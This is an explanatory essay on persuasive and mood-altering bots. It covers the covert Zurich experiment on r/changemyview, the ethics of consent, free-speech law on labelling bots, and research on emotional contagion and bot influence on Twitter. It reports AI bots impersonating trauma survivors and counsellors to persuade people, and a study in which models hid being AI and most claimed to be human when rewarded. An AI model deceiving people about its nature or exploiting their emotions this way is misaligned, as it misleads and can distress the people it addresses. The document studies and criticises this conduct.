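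Personalised replies won deltas, which users give to say an argument has moved them, 18% of the time. Replies based on the post alone won them 17% of the time, replies in the community's style 9%, and human comments about 3%. So profiling strangers, the most intrusive part of the design, made almost no measurable difference. The percentages cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the team answered, because it had to discard those that were later deleted. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) adds that the team did not control for trolls or other bots, and may partly have measured how well its bots persuaded other software. Deltas also don't show a lasting change of mind or measure mood.

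The bots used emotion to persuade. Their accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces a long comment in which the supposed author says a woman of 22 "targeted" him when he was 15. After Reddit allowed moderators to release an archive of the comments, *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. The bots claimed a personal identity in 43% and first-hand experience in 65%. In about 20%, an emotional reaction replaced an argument. A language model classified the comments, and the people who checked samples tended to find more emotional appeals than it had. Nobody measured how these stories made readers feel.

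### How the forum, Reddit and the university reacted

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had finished, and the moderators told members on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the researchers' defence that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but thought the subject was important enough to justify the breach.

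The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university. They said they had helped many researchers who approached them first, but these researchers had manipulated members without asking. They also said the study was unnecessary, since OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's debates. "People who visit our sub deserve a space free from this type of intrusion," they wrote (quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025).

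Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The same article prints an instruction in which the researchers falsely told a language model that the users had given informed consent.

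The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The team's draft nevertheless describes the study as approved. Alpert and Adams say the committee had considered only arguments based on values, and that the team never sought approval for its switch to personalised ones.

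At first the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, because it considered the insights important and the risks "minimal". Within days the researchers decided not to publish. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would consult online communities before future experiments.

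According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also said that the researchers alone were responsible, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. Zurich's data protection commissioner was worried about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because it was unclear whom to investigate.

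### Was there any need to do it without consent?

None of the people the Zurich bots answered had agreed to take part, and lack of consent was also the main complaint about Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion. Defenders can reply that research ethics allows some research without consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions under which American rules let a committee waive consent. The study must carry no more than minimal risk and be impracticable without the waiver, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and researchers should give participants further information afterwards where appropriate.

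These rules did not bind a team in Zurich, but the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst applies similar ones in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025). She adds that participants must be able to withdraw their data once they learn the truth. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school before studying it.

The hardest condition to judge is whether the research could practicably have been done with consent. In their draft, the researchers made the fair point that paid volunteers who know they are being watched may not behave naturally. But researchers have learned much of the same from people who agreed to be studied. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants consented to a study and then argued with a partner without being told whether it was a human or an AI. *The Hidden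 Puppet Master* (2026) gave chatbots secret incentives to influence people who had consented to the study, and explained the deception to those people at the end.

Volunteers can take part in long experiments during ordinary use. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One version argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them it was doing so. Over eight weeks it shifted opinions by 0.034 of a standard deviation, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. The comparison is uneven because the stealthy bot could argue only when the topic came up, and it hid its aim but not that it was a machine. The study also measured opinions, not moods. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that influence works best in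 secret.

Krafft and colleagues report that psychologists accept deception in research if the benefits justify it and participants eventually learn the truth. Economists generally forbid it, mainly because people who expect to be deceived behave differently in later experiments. Researchers in both fields tend to find withholding information easier to excuse than lying. The hashtag bots mostly kept silent about being bots, whereas the Zurich bots claimed to have lived through things that never happened.

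### Distress

Hurst thinks the Zurich study probably wouldn't have qualified as low-risk research because its bots invented traumas. A low-risk study exposes people only to what they meet in daily life, where people don't usually share traumatic events. A comment could have humiliated a reader or brought back a bad memory. Hurst concedes that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen that the bots would pretend to be abuse victims.

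The university said the risks were minimal. A defender could add that the rape-survivor story appeared under a post about sexual violence against men, where readers might expect such accounts from real people. That is true, but real survivors who replied with their own experiences would have been confiding in software. The researchers' manual review was meant to prevent harm, but the story passed it.

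The experiment also put people at risk beyond those who posted opinions. Sen and colleagues compare such experiments to medical challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers and have to watch for infections that spread to outsiders. A comment on a public forum can reach anyone who opens the thread, and its author cannot identify those readers, check how they are doing or look after them.

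### Who decides what is good for people?

A bot that encourages flu shots or politeness seems harmless partly because most people already approve of both. An operator who secretly makes people calmer about a dangerous workplace could also claim good intentions. Defenders of such bots reply that moderators enforce politeness without asking each member, but members know about the moderators and can complain or leave.

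The Reddit bot that answered insults is easier to defend than most undisclosed bots, because it deceived people who were attacking others, and did so partly for the sake of those they attacked. Someone who deceives lonely people for their own good cannot use this defence.

Well-meant interventions can also do harm. Straub and Burton describe a Twitter experiment that sent corrective replies to 2,000 people who had shared false political news. Those people then shared more low-quality, partisan and toxic material. USC Viterbi's *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (2024) reports that hostile replies made members of hate groups about 10% more likely to leave. Burghardt, one of the researchers, warned that such replies also make Reddit more hostile and could push people towards more extreme forums, effects that a count of departures alone would miss.

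### What discovery does to trust

After the Zurich experiment became public, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members of r/changemyview would still trust that they were talking to people, and how the forum could function if they didn't. One reader of Retraction Watch replied that this trust was already misplaced. On that view, the researchers did members a service by showing how easily bots could pass as people. The researchers reported in their draft that no user had raised a suspicion, though Reddit's systems had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Alpert and Adams.

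Nobody measured the forum's trust before and after, so the size of the damage is unknown. But for anyone who judges by results, even slight damage can matter, because it affects everyone in the forum, not only the people the bot addressed. Suppose a bot comforts 1,000 people in a forum of 100,000, and each of them gains one unit of well-being. If discovery would lower every member's well-being by 0.05 units, and the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 units, which cancels the gain. These numbers are invented, and a smaller forum or a better disguise would change the result.

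Debriefing helps researchers with this problem more than it helps other operators. Researchers can tell participants what happened and why after a study ends. The operator of a bot that secretly cheers up lonely users has a reason never to tell them, because doing so would destroy much of the comfort, and users who are never told don't get the chance to object.

### Letting users help set the rules

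In February 2025, while the Zurich experiment was still running, Straub and Burton proposed that social media users should help decide what researchers may do to them. Randomly chosen users would be paid to sit on citizen juries and deliberate on particular studies, with help from independent facilitators. In design workshops, users and researchers would decide together how to ask for consent and assess risks. A small group could try an experiment first and say whether it felt intrusive. Researchers would agree in advance to stop if, for instance, many participants reported serious distress. Ethics committees would consider the results but still make the final decision.

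Jaidka and Ahmed also suggest consulting communities and prohibiting researchers' bots from impersonating people in debate forums. Such rules would have stopped the Zurich study in the form it took.

Consulting people about a covert experiment can undermine it, because those who have heard about the bots will look out for them. A jury drawn from elsewhere on the platform would avoid some of this problem. Another reader of Retraction Watch suggested a different solution, borrowed from the ethicist Sissela Bok's discussion of war plans, in which the public can agree to a type of secret without hearing the details of each one. Researchers could ask a forum whether it would ever accept deceptive posts for research, long before they planned any. The reader suspected that r/changemyview would have said no, but thought researchers should have asked anyway.

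Straub and Burton address their proposal to academic researchers, who usually answer to an ethics committee. Koko ran its trial without one, and a political operator or a stranger who wants to cheer people up doesn't need a committee's permission either.

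## The case for protecting bots as a form of speech

People who see bots as a way of speaking would be alarmed by a requirement to get permission before running one. On this view, a bot's messages belong to the person who runs it, just as a leaflet's words belong to whoever had it printed, so rules against emotional or unlabelled bots restrict a human speaker. Plenty of lawful speech tries to make people angry or hopeful, and it doesn't require a licence.

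### Haeg's defence of political bots

In *The Ethics of Political Bots* (2017), the philosopher Jonas Haeg defends only what he calls personal bots, which are human-looking accounts that automatically post their owner's sincere political opinions in messages the owner wrote beforehand. He sets aside bots that spread hate speech or lies, which he thinks are obviously wrong, and bots that share neutral facts, which he thinks are obviously good. A personal bot reaches more people than its owner could alone, but so do posters, newspaper columns and paid advertisements. Haeg therefore looks for an objection that applies to personal bots but not to these other methods.

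One objection is that bots are too effective. Haeg replies that a tool can be more effective than talking to people in the street without being too effective. If one campaign bought all the advertising time on television, he would limit how much anyone can buy, and he would accept a similar limit on bots. Because bots are cheap, they might even help people who cannot match the spending of the rich.

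Bots might also corrupt political debate by adding participants who are not people. Haeg imagines writing his political tweets in advance and letting a script post them while he is away for the weekend. The script adds no more participants to the debate than if he had stayed at home and posted the tweets himself. Personal bots differ from this script because they post from extra accounts under other names, but people already run several anonymous accounts by hand.

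Haeg also responds to the charge that bots are deceitful. He distinguishes two operators who both hide that their bots are bots. One wants readers to mistake the bots for real supporters and be swayed by their number. The other only wants readers to consider the message, and hides the automation because people who distrust bots would ignore it. This second operator would be just as content if readers recognized the bots and took the message seriously anyway. Haeg doubts that the second case counts as deception, and adds that if it does, the value of spreading relevant information might outweigh the deception.

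This is his weakest answer. People who ignore automated messages have decided what deserves their attention, and the operator hides the automation to override that decision. The same argument would excuse a telephone salesman who pretends to be conducting a survey because people hang up on salesmen.

Bots can influence opinion, even when they aren't designed to, by making a candidate look more popular or an issue more pressing than it is. Haeg answers that uneven news coverage and energetic canvassing do this too, and that research on polls suggests few voters switch sides because of a candidate's popularity. Rival bots might also cancel out each other's effect on opinion, but this argument does not carry over to feelings, since bots posting angry messages on both sides could leave everyone angrier.

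If everybody ran bots, they might cause chaos and distrust. Haeg imagines 6 million supporters of two candidates running 100 bots each, which would make 600 million bots (he writes 300 million, apparently a slip). He expects platforms to cap the number and users to install blockers, as they did with spam. Some bots would still get through, and he welcomes that because they would show people opinions they otherwise never see, although those people would have chosen to block bots.

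The last objection is that allowing harmless bots may let malicious ones flourish, because nobody can reliably tell the two apart. Haeg thought this was too pessimistic, since researchers could already count and trace bots.

Haeg's defence covers few of today's mood-changing bots, because it assumes that the owner wrote every message. A language model writes replies that its operator may never read. Wynne, in *Is This a Bot?* (2026), tested eight leading models. All eight hid that they were AI when the operator told them to, and seven claimed to be human without being told to when the task rewarded it. Haeg also assumes that the operator wants people to think about information. He does not defend an operator who wants a political group to be furious, whatever its members believe.

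### What American law protects

American law protects emotional expression more than Haeg's argument does. The First Amendment bars the government from restricting speech, and the Supreme Court has applied it to flag burning and violent video games. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, conclude that it also covers bots, because humans create the software, the Court has said that the basic principles of free speech stay the same when a new medium appears, and readers have their own right to receive what a bot writes.

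Courts have not settled how far First Amendment protection extends to chatbots. A mother sued the companion-app company Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. The court refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and the parties later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, Thayer (2026) argues that chatbots deserve much weaker protection than social media because they work more like interactive services than public squares.

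A law that requires labels makes operators say something they would rather not say, even though it doesn't stop them from speaking. The Supreme Court calls this compelled speech, and has ruled, for example, that New Hampshire could not force drivers to display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their number plates. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that judges apply to such laws.

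| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which governments rarely manage to show |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

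A law that made a shop label its sales bot would probably face one of the two easier tests. A private citizen's political bot sells nothing, so a law that made its owner label it would probably face strict scrutiny.

Recent rulings on compelled disclosure suggest how judges might treat labels, though they concern other kinds of statement. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring social media companies to tell minors about the health effects of their platforms (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). One lesson in AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* is that courts will closely scrutinise laws that make platforms deliver statements they dispute.

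California did better in March 2026, when a judge declined to suspend its law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI had challenged the law. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech but applied the *Central Hudson* test, and warned that xAI might still win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and the state has defended the law there (Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). In a separate case, the same court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations but paused a requirement to report climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

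Judges seem more willing to make companies state how a product works than to make them suggest that it is harmful, though Sokhansanj and Arnold see this as a possible pattern, not a formal rule. If so, a law requiring a commercial bot to say "this account is automated" has a fair chance of surviving in court. The chance is lower for a law requiring it to say "this bot may be trying to change your mood", because the operator could dispute that statement.

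### Objections to a general duty to label

Lamo and Calo object that a law requiring every bot to identify itself would cover both too much and too little. It would apply to artists whose work depends on leaving people unsure whether they are dealing with a machine. It would also have applied to an experiment by Kevin Munger, whose human-looking Twitter bots rebuked people for using a racist slur. Use of the slur fell most when the rebuke seemed to come from a white man with many followers, though the study did not measure anyone's feelings. But the law would do little about bots that inflate a politician's following or flood a hashtag with abuse, because the harm comes from their number, whether or not they are labelled.

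The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, raised similar objections to California's bot bill in 2018. It asked lawmakers to explain why it matters whether a bot or a human is speaking. In its view, rigging an election with fake support is a harm that justifies restricting speech, but mistaking a bot for a person is not in itself such a harm. People can accept this legal argument and still think the false impression wrongs its victims, since many lies are legal.

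Enforcement also threatens the right to speak anonymously. In *Talley v. California* (1960) the Supreme Court struck down a ban on handbills that did not carry a name and address, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) it struck down a similar rule for campaign literature. But the Court has upheld disclosure rules for campaign advertisements. Lamo and Calo imagine an anonymous account that keeps criticising a local politician, who tells a prosecutor that it must be an unlabelled bot. The prosecutor can hardly investigate without finding out who runs the account. If a human is writing the posts, that person loses their anonymity despite having broken no law.

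Platforms could avoid such cases by checking in advance that every user is human, but that would burden speech too. In December 2025 a court found that a Texas law requiring proof of age to download apps probably violated the First Amendment. In the ruling, available on FindLaw, the court compared the law to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. A check that didn't reveal the user's name would be less intrusive.

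### Who would count as a bot?

A 2019 US Senate bill would have covered any automated process meant to replicate human activity online. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* points out that this includes scheduled tweets. The bill would therefore have covered a councillor who writes ten tweets on Sunday and schedules them for the week, even though she is not running a bot in the usual sense.

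A man who writes English poorly might ask a language model to rewrite his posts, and there is no obvious point at which he stops being the author. A reader commenting on McKee (2022), *Should AI systems have to identify themselves?*, asks whether people must label an answer if they used a grammar checker, had ChatGPT make it smoother, or picked the best of four drafts it wrote. Axios' *Labeling won't solve AI's problems* (2023) predicted that labels would lose their meaning as more people work this way.

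A satirist might run a bot that argues endlessly with anyone who replies, to mock people who cannot resist an argument. It would be a bot under any definition, but labelling it as one would spoil the joke. Bot rules could also affect a disabled woman who composes every post herself but dictates it through speech software. A broad definition of a bot could cover her software, and even under a narrow one, a platform that looks for human typing or mouse movements might flag her.

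California's final wording covers only accounts where a person is behind few or none of the posts, so it does not cover the councillor or the woman who dictates. It may also leave out some deceptive operators. A researcher reviewed every comment in the Zurich experiment, so the team could have argued that those accounts were not bots. An operator with a thousand accounts could pay clerks to click "approve" and then make the same argument.

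### When a human gets the label

Suppose a widow posts about her husband's death and a platform wrongly labels her account as automated. Some people who would have comforted her scroll past. She may also lose the account, as the Knight First Amendment Institute warns, because many platforms ban bots. To get the label removed, she would probably have to prove who she is. That would be a nuisance for her, but it could endanger a journalist or someone hiding from a violent partner.

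People can also cause such mistakes deliberately by filing false reports. An early version of California's bill would have given platforms 72 hours to decide whether to label or remove any account that a user reported. EFF objected that platforms could comply by removing accounts without checking them, so anyone could silence an opponent by filing a report. White supremacists had already used platforms' complaint systems to get Black Lives Matter activists' posts removed. The legislature dropped the provision. Without malicious reports, how often a platform would mislabel people depends on the accuracy of its detection software.

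### Replies from supporters of labels

Supporters of labels answer that a label leaves the message intact. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, considers labels on synthetic content an essential first step against propaganda and deception. Two scholars interviewed in First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?* think mandatory labels are the most effective remedy the Constitution is likely to allow for fabricated political videos. *Automated Propaganda*, however, opposes laws requiring labels, even for political content.

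For most political bots, supporters of labeling rules have the better argument. The operator of a labeled bot can still say everything, and loses only the extra attention that people give to a fellow human. A right to speak does not include a right to that attention. This argument is weaker for satirists, whose disguise is part of the message, and it does not help people who are wrongly labeled as bots.

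Supporters also point out that one operator with thousands of accounts fakes thousands of speakers. In the earlier swimming-pool example, one operator had 300 accounts, and neighbours who would ignore one angry parent may take notice of twenty. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review compares fabricated political content to counterfeit goods, which are illegal even when they are as good as the originals. Similarly, a fake parent's argument may be as sound as a real parent's, but it is not evidence that another parent agrees. Haeg and EFF both accept that the number of accounts can justify regulation.

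Another reply is that somebody should be answerable for speech. In *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy*, Vică, Voinea and colleagues (2026) discuss humanlike digital agents in virtual reality that could create "synthetic majorities". They propose a principle of accountable free expression, under which someone takes responsibility for what is said, economic power does not dominate debate, and people can verify where political messages come from. Defenders of bots should find the first demand hard to reject, because if a bot's words are its operator's speech, the operator cannot disown them when they do harm.

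Verifying the origin of every message could destroy anonymity, but bot operators can be held accountable without everyone being identified first. Lamo and Calo describe a test that many American courts use before they reveal an anonymous speaker in a defamation case. The person suing must notify the speaker, identify the offending statements and produce evidence for every part of the claim. The judge then weighs the harm to each side. Bot operators could likewise stay anonymous until somebody produced evidence that they had broken the law.

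### Which bots could the law still restrict?

Lamo and Calo would first use existing laws against harassment, fraud and election interference. If those fell short, they would allow new rules for particular kinds of bot, each justified by a specific harm. People accused of being bots would need a way to prove they are human without giving their names. Lamo and Calo suggest beginning with commercial bots, because the Constitution protects advertising less than political speech. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment, also recommends expanding the commercial part of California's law, which would make the law look less like one aimed at political speech. EFF would accept labels on bots that operators deploy in large numbers to win votes.

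On these terms, lawmakers could ban the dating app's fake admirer, which tricks people into paying. They could probably require labels on a large network of bots that angers a political group to swing an election. A single bot that angers people about politics in general would be much harder to restrict.

The companion bot that uses guilt is already labeled as a bot, so a law against this tactic would have to regulate what the bot says. Such a law might be easier to defend because the bot has a commercial purpose, though a sad goodbye is not obviously an advertisement. The operator of the bot that secretly cheers up lonely users would have the strongest claim to protection against government regulation, because that bot sells nothing and seeks no votes. That claim would not apply against a platform that banned the bot, because the First Amendment does not bind private companies.

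## Do bots change how people feel, and by how much?

Anyone who wants to restrict bots on the grounds that they harm people by changing their moods must first show that text on a screen can change how readers feel, and that bots do this to the people they reach. Researchers have tested the first claim in large experiments, but the evidence for the second comes almost entirely from observing Twitter.

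### Do feelings spread through text?

The largest test took place on Facebook from 11 to 18 January 2012 and involved no bots. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, described it in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). The experiment changed the News Feed, the ranked list of friends' posts, for 689,003 people who used the site in English. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and used a separate list in the same way to identify negative posts. It then hid some of the positive posts from one set of people and some of the negative posts from another. Depending on the person, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the feed loaded. The posts stayed visible on friends' own pages.

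Hiding posts also shortens a feed, so each group had a comparison group that lost a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words people wrote that week, with about 155,000 people in each group.

| Posts hidden | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.1 percentage points fewer (d = 0.02) | 0.04 points more (d = 0.001) |
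| Negative | 0.06 points more (d = 0.008) | 0.07 points fewer (d = 0.02) |

People who saw fewer positive posts wrote one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per thousand words. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive words per thousand.

The figure d is a standard measure of effect size:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

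The standard deviation measures how much individuals ordinarily differ. If scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.02, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If d is 0.001, the figure is 50.03%. The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote. Those who were shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their comparison group.

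Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions "influence our own moods", but they never asked anyone about their mood. People often match the tone of those around them without feeling any different. The researchers argue that simple copying cannot explain the results, because people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words, but someone trying to fit in with a more cheerful feed would do that too. Because the software chose people at random, the experiment is strong evidence that a feed changes what people write, but only indirect evidence about what they feel.

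### The dispute over consent

Facebook did not ask these people whether they wanted to take part. According to the article, they had given informed consent by accepting the company's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, decided that its ethics programme did not cover the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

PNAS, which published the article, expects its authors to follow the Common Rule, the American policy on research with human subjects. The policy usually calls for informed consent and a chance to opt out, but it did not bind Facebook, a private company. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (July 2014), editor-in-chief Inder Verma defended the decision to publish but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with those principles. The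 journal did not retract the article or question its results.

### Asking people what they feel

Emilio Ferrara and Zeyao Yang avoided the ethical problem by not altering people's feeds. For *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, they studied 3,800 random Twitter users during one week in September 2014, looking at the tweets each user could have seen in the hour before each of their posts. Before a user posted a negative tweet, 21.6% of those earlier tweets were negative, compared with 17.3% in a random mixture of everybody's feeds. Before a positive tweet, 38.9% were positive, compared with 34.4%.

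These gaps of 4.3 and 4.5 percentage points measure how unusual a feed was before an emotional tweet, not how much the feed changed what people wrote, so they can't be compared directly with Facebook's much smaller figures. They also have other possible causes. Gloomy people may follow gloomy people, and a lost football match can upset a user and the user's friends within the same hour. The software that scored the tweets was also only 61% accurate for positive emotion and 73% for negative in earlier tests on MySpace.

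On Vent, a social network, users label each post with what they are feeling, such as "lonely" or "hopeful", so software doesn't have to guess. Takahashi and Tsugawa (2026), in *Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent*, applied a similar method to about a million posts. For all seven kinds of emotion they examined, a user's feed contained more of that emotion than usual in the three hours before the user posted it. The increase was greatest for the category that includes "hopeful" and "determined", which had 1.6 times its usual share. Happy posts were also slightly more common before angry ones, perhaps because other people's happiness can cause envy.

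The labels are better evidence of feeling than word counts because users chose them. But friends on Vent may express similar feelings because they are alike or are reacting to the same events, and the researchers could not tell which posts users had read. They describe their results as associations, not proof of cause.

The experiment on partisan hostility mentioned at the start, run on X and published in *Science* in 2025, combined random assignment with people's own reports of their feelings. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes how 1,256 American users agreed to install a browser extension during the 2024 election season. A language model identified political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as hatred of the other party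 or support for political violence. After three ordinary days, the extension pushed these posts far down some people's feeds for a week, so they saw 91% fewer. Other people saw about 11 extra hostile posts a day. Participants rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points lower and their sadness 3.7 points lower than a comparison group did. Those who saw more hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points higher and their sadness 4.4 points higher. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. About three-quarters of participants later said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience.

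The surveys appeared close to where the extension had moved or added a hostile post, so they probably measured reactions near their strongest. After the week ended, the researchers also asked how often people had felt these emotions while reading social media, and found no significant difference. That question had only five answers, from "never" to "all the time", and could have missed a small change. People's attitudes towards the other party did last, and were still about two points warmer or colder on a 100-point scale. The experiment is good evidence that posts can cause brief anger and sadness, but the researchers did not find a change in mood.

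### Are bots more emotional than humans?

If hostile posts make people angry, bots that write or spread them could too. Much of the research looks at what bots post without measuring how readers react.

For *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (2018), Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico collected nearly 4 million tweets about the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017. Software classed almost a third of the accounts as bots. These accounts produced 24% of all posts and 39% of replies, and mostly targeted humans who already had many connections. Among supporters of independence, some of the most hostile language came only from bots, including messages that combined a hashtag meaning "they are beasts" with other hashtags.

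The study supports its title's claim about exposure, but it did not measure anyone's feelings, and its data suggest that bots often echoed emotions people were already expressing. Bots' messages to supporters of independence were negative on average, but so were the messages that human supporters sent one another. Among opponents of independence, both kinds of message were positive on average. The researchers read a sample of 2,413 tweets and found that the bots had mainly passed on news headlines from popular accounts. The violence on the day of the vote would have upset people even without bots.

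Findings from other studies differ on whether bots are more emotional than humans. Ng found similar levels of emotional language in both. *Social Bots' Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* cites research that found that bots expressed less extreme sentiment than humans during the 2014 Indian election. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites a study that found that anger spread from bots to humans in American discussions of COVID-19.

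In *Echoes of Automation*, Bal and Pacheco (2025) got different results from the same 315 million tweets about Brazilian politics depending on which accounts they counted as bots. Their software scored each account from 0 to 1 for how much it resembled a bot. The bots' average tone was steadier than the humans' when they counted every account above 0.5 or 0.7 as a bot, but it swung more sharply when they counted only accounts above 0.9. They suggest that these accounts may be more provocative. But a higher threshold also leaves fewer accounts, and an average of fewer tweets tends to swing more, whatever their tone.

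### What happened to people who replied to bots

The study of the Extinction Rebellion climate protests comes closer to measuring an effect on people. The published version is Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*. The team matched its 184 comparison users to the 303 people who had replied to a bot on ten public measures, such as how many followers someone had and how quickly that number was growing. Software rated the tone of each tweet in the 30 days before and after from −1 to +1, and the team estimated the effect as

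(change among people who replied to a bot) − (change among matched users)

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any influence that affected both groups equally. One can work out the averages from the preprint's simplest model, and they show where the reported drop in sentiment came from.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to a bot | −0.022 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
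| Matched users | −0.121 | −0.026 | +0.095 |
| Estimated effect | | | −0.112 |

The people who had replied to bots hardly changed. Most of the effect comes from the matched users, whose tweets became less negative. Perhaps the bots kept the people who replied to them from becoming less negative too. Or the matched users may have had an unusually bad month beforehand and then returned to normal. The groups started 0.1 apart and ended almost level, which fits the second explanation at least as well.

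The method is valid only if sentiment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the bots. Li and colleagues tested whether it had done so before the replies. A p-value below 0.05 would have suggested that it had not. Theirs was 0.076, so the groups narrowly passed.

The estimated effect was largest among people who were neutral about the protests and absent among opponents. In the preprint's figures, as in the table, neutral users who had replied to a bot became slightly less negative, while the matched users became much more positive.

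The bots did not seem to change people's minds about the protests. The team had ChatGPT rate each person's support for the protests from their tweets. About 7% of those who had replied to a bot switched sides, compared with 6% of the matched users. Another 9% of those who had replied and 10% of the matched users moved towards neutrality.

People also chose whether to answer a bot, and follower counts do not show who is inclined to argue with strangers or who was already getting upset.

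### Who influences whom?

Timing might show whether bots lead human feeling or follow it. In the preprint, Li and colleagues examined four bursts of tweeting about the protests and tested whether the tone of bots' tweets helped to predict the tone of humans' tweets about half an hour later. It did in three of the four, and they drew the strong conclusion that bots were driving the sentiment of heated discussions.

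The published version uses a different statistical model, which also accounts for news coverage, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The tone of humans' tweets helped to predict the tone of bots' tweets in three bursts, while the reverse was true in only one, where the influence ran in both directions. Li and colleagues now say that humans drove the sentiment, although bots had the stronger influence on how much people tweeted in two bursts.

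The preprint's result was already weak. In one of its three bursts, the pattern appeared at the main threshold for calling an account a bot but at none of the five others the team tried. Neither version can prove cause, because a news story might reach one group of accounts first and make that group seem to lead the other. Anyone who cites this research as evidence that bots control the mood of a debate is relying on a claim the team has dropped.

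### Bots and the ties between activists

In a 2026 study of Black Lives Matter, the same team measured people's connections instead of their tone. Li and colleagues mapped who had retweeted whom among the movement's core participants on 7–8 June 2020, at the height of the protests, and again on 1–2 September. For each of 3,291 people, they calculated the share of pairs among that person's human contacts that were connected. Someone with four contacts has six possible pairs, so three connected pairs give a score of 0.5.

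The more links a person's contacts had to bots in June, the further the score tended to fall by September, mainly among supporters of the movement. The team found a similar pattern in several hundred close-knit communities. It counted bots linked to a person's contacts but excluded any the person had dealt with directly, so that the result would depend less on the person's own choices.

This reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, because the contacts chose what to retweet. Bots may also gather in the busiest groups, which might break up quickly after a protest even without bots. Li and colleagues write that bots may weaken activism by "dissolving the ties" that sustain it, but an association can't show that they do. The study also didn't measure mood. People who stop retweeting each other may feel lonelier, or may just have moved on to another subject.

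### What the software and the dates leave uncertain

All these studies of bots on Twitter rely on detection software, and its errors can distort the results in either direction. In tests of the program used in the Catalan study, 92% of the accounts it classified as bots were bots. But results also depend on how much data the software has. Ng found that an account's classification could switch between "bot" and "human" as more of its posts were collected, and recommends using at least 20 tweets or ten days' worth.

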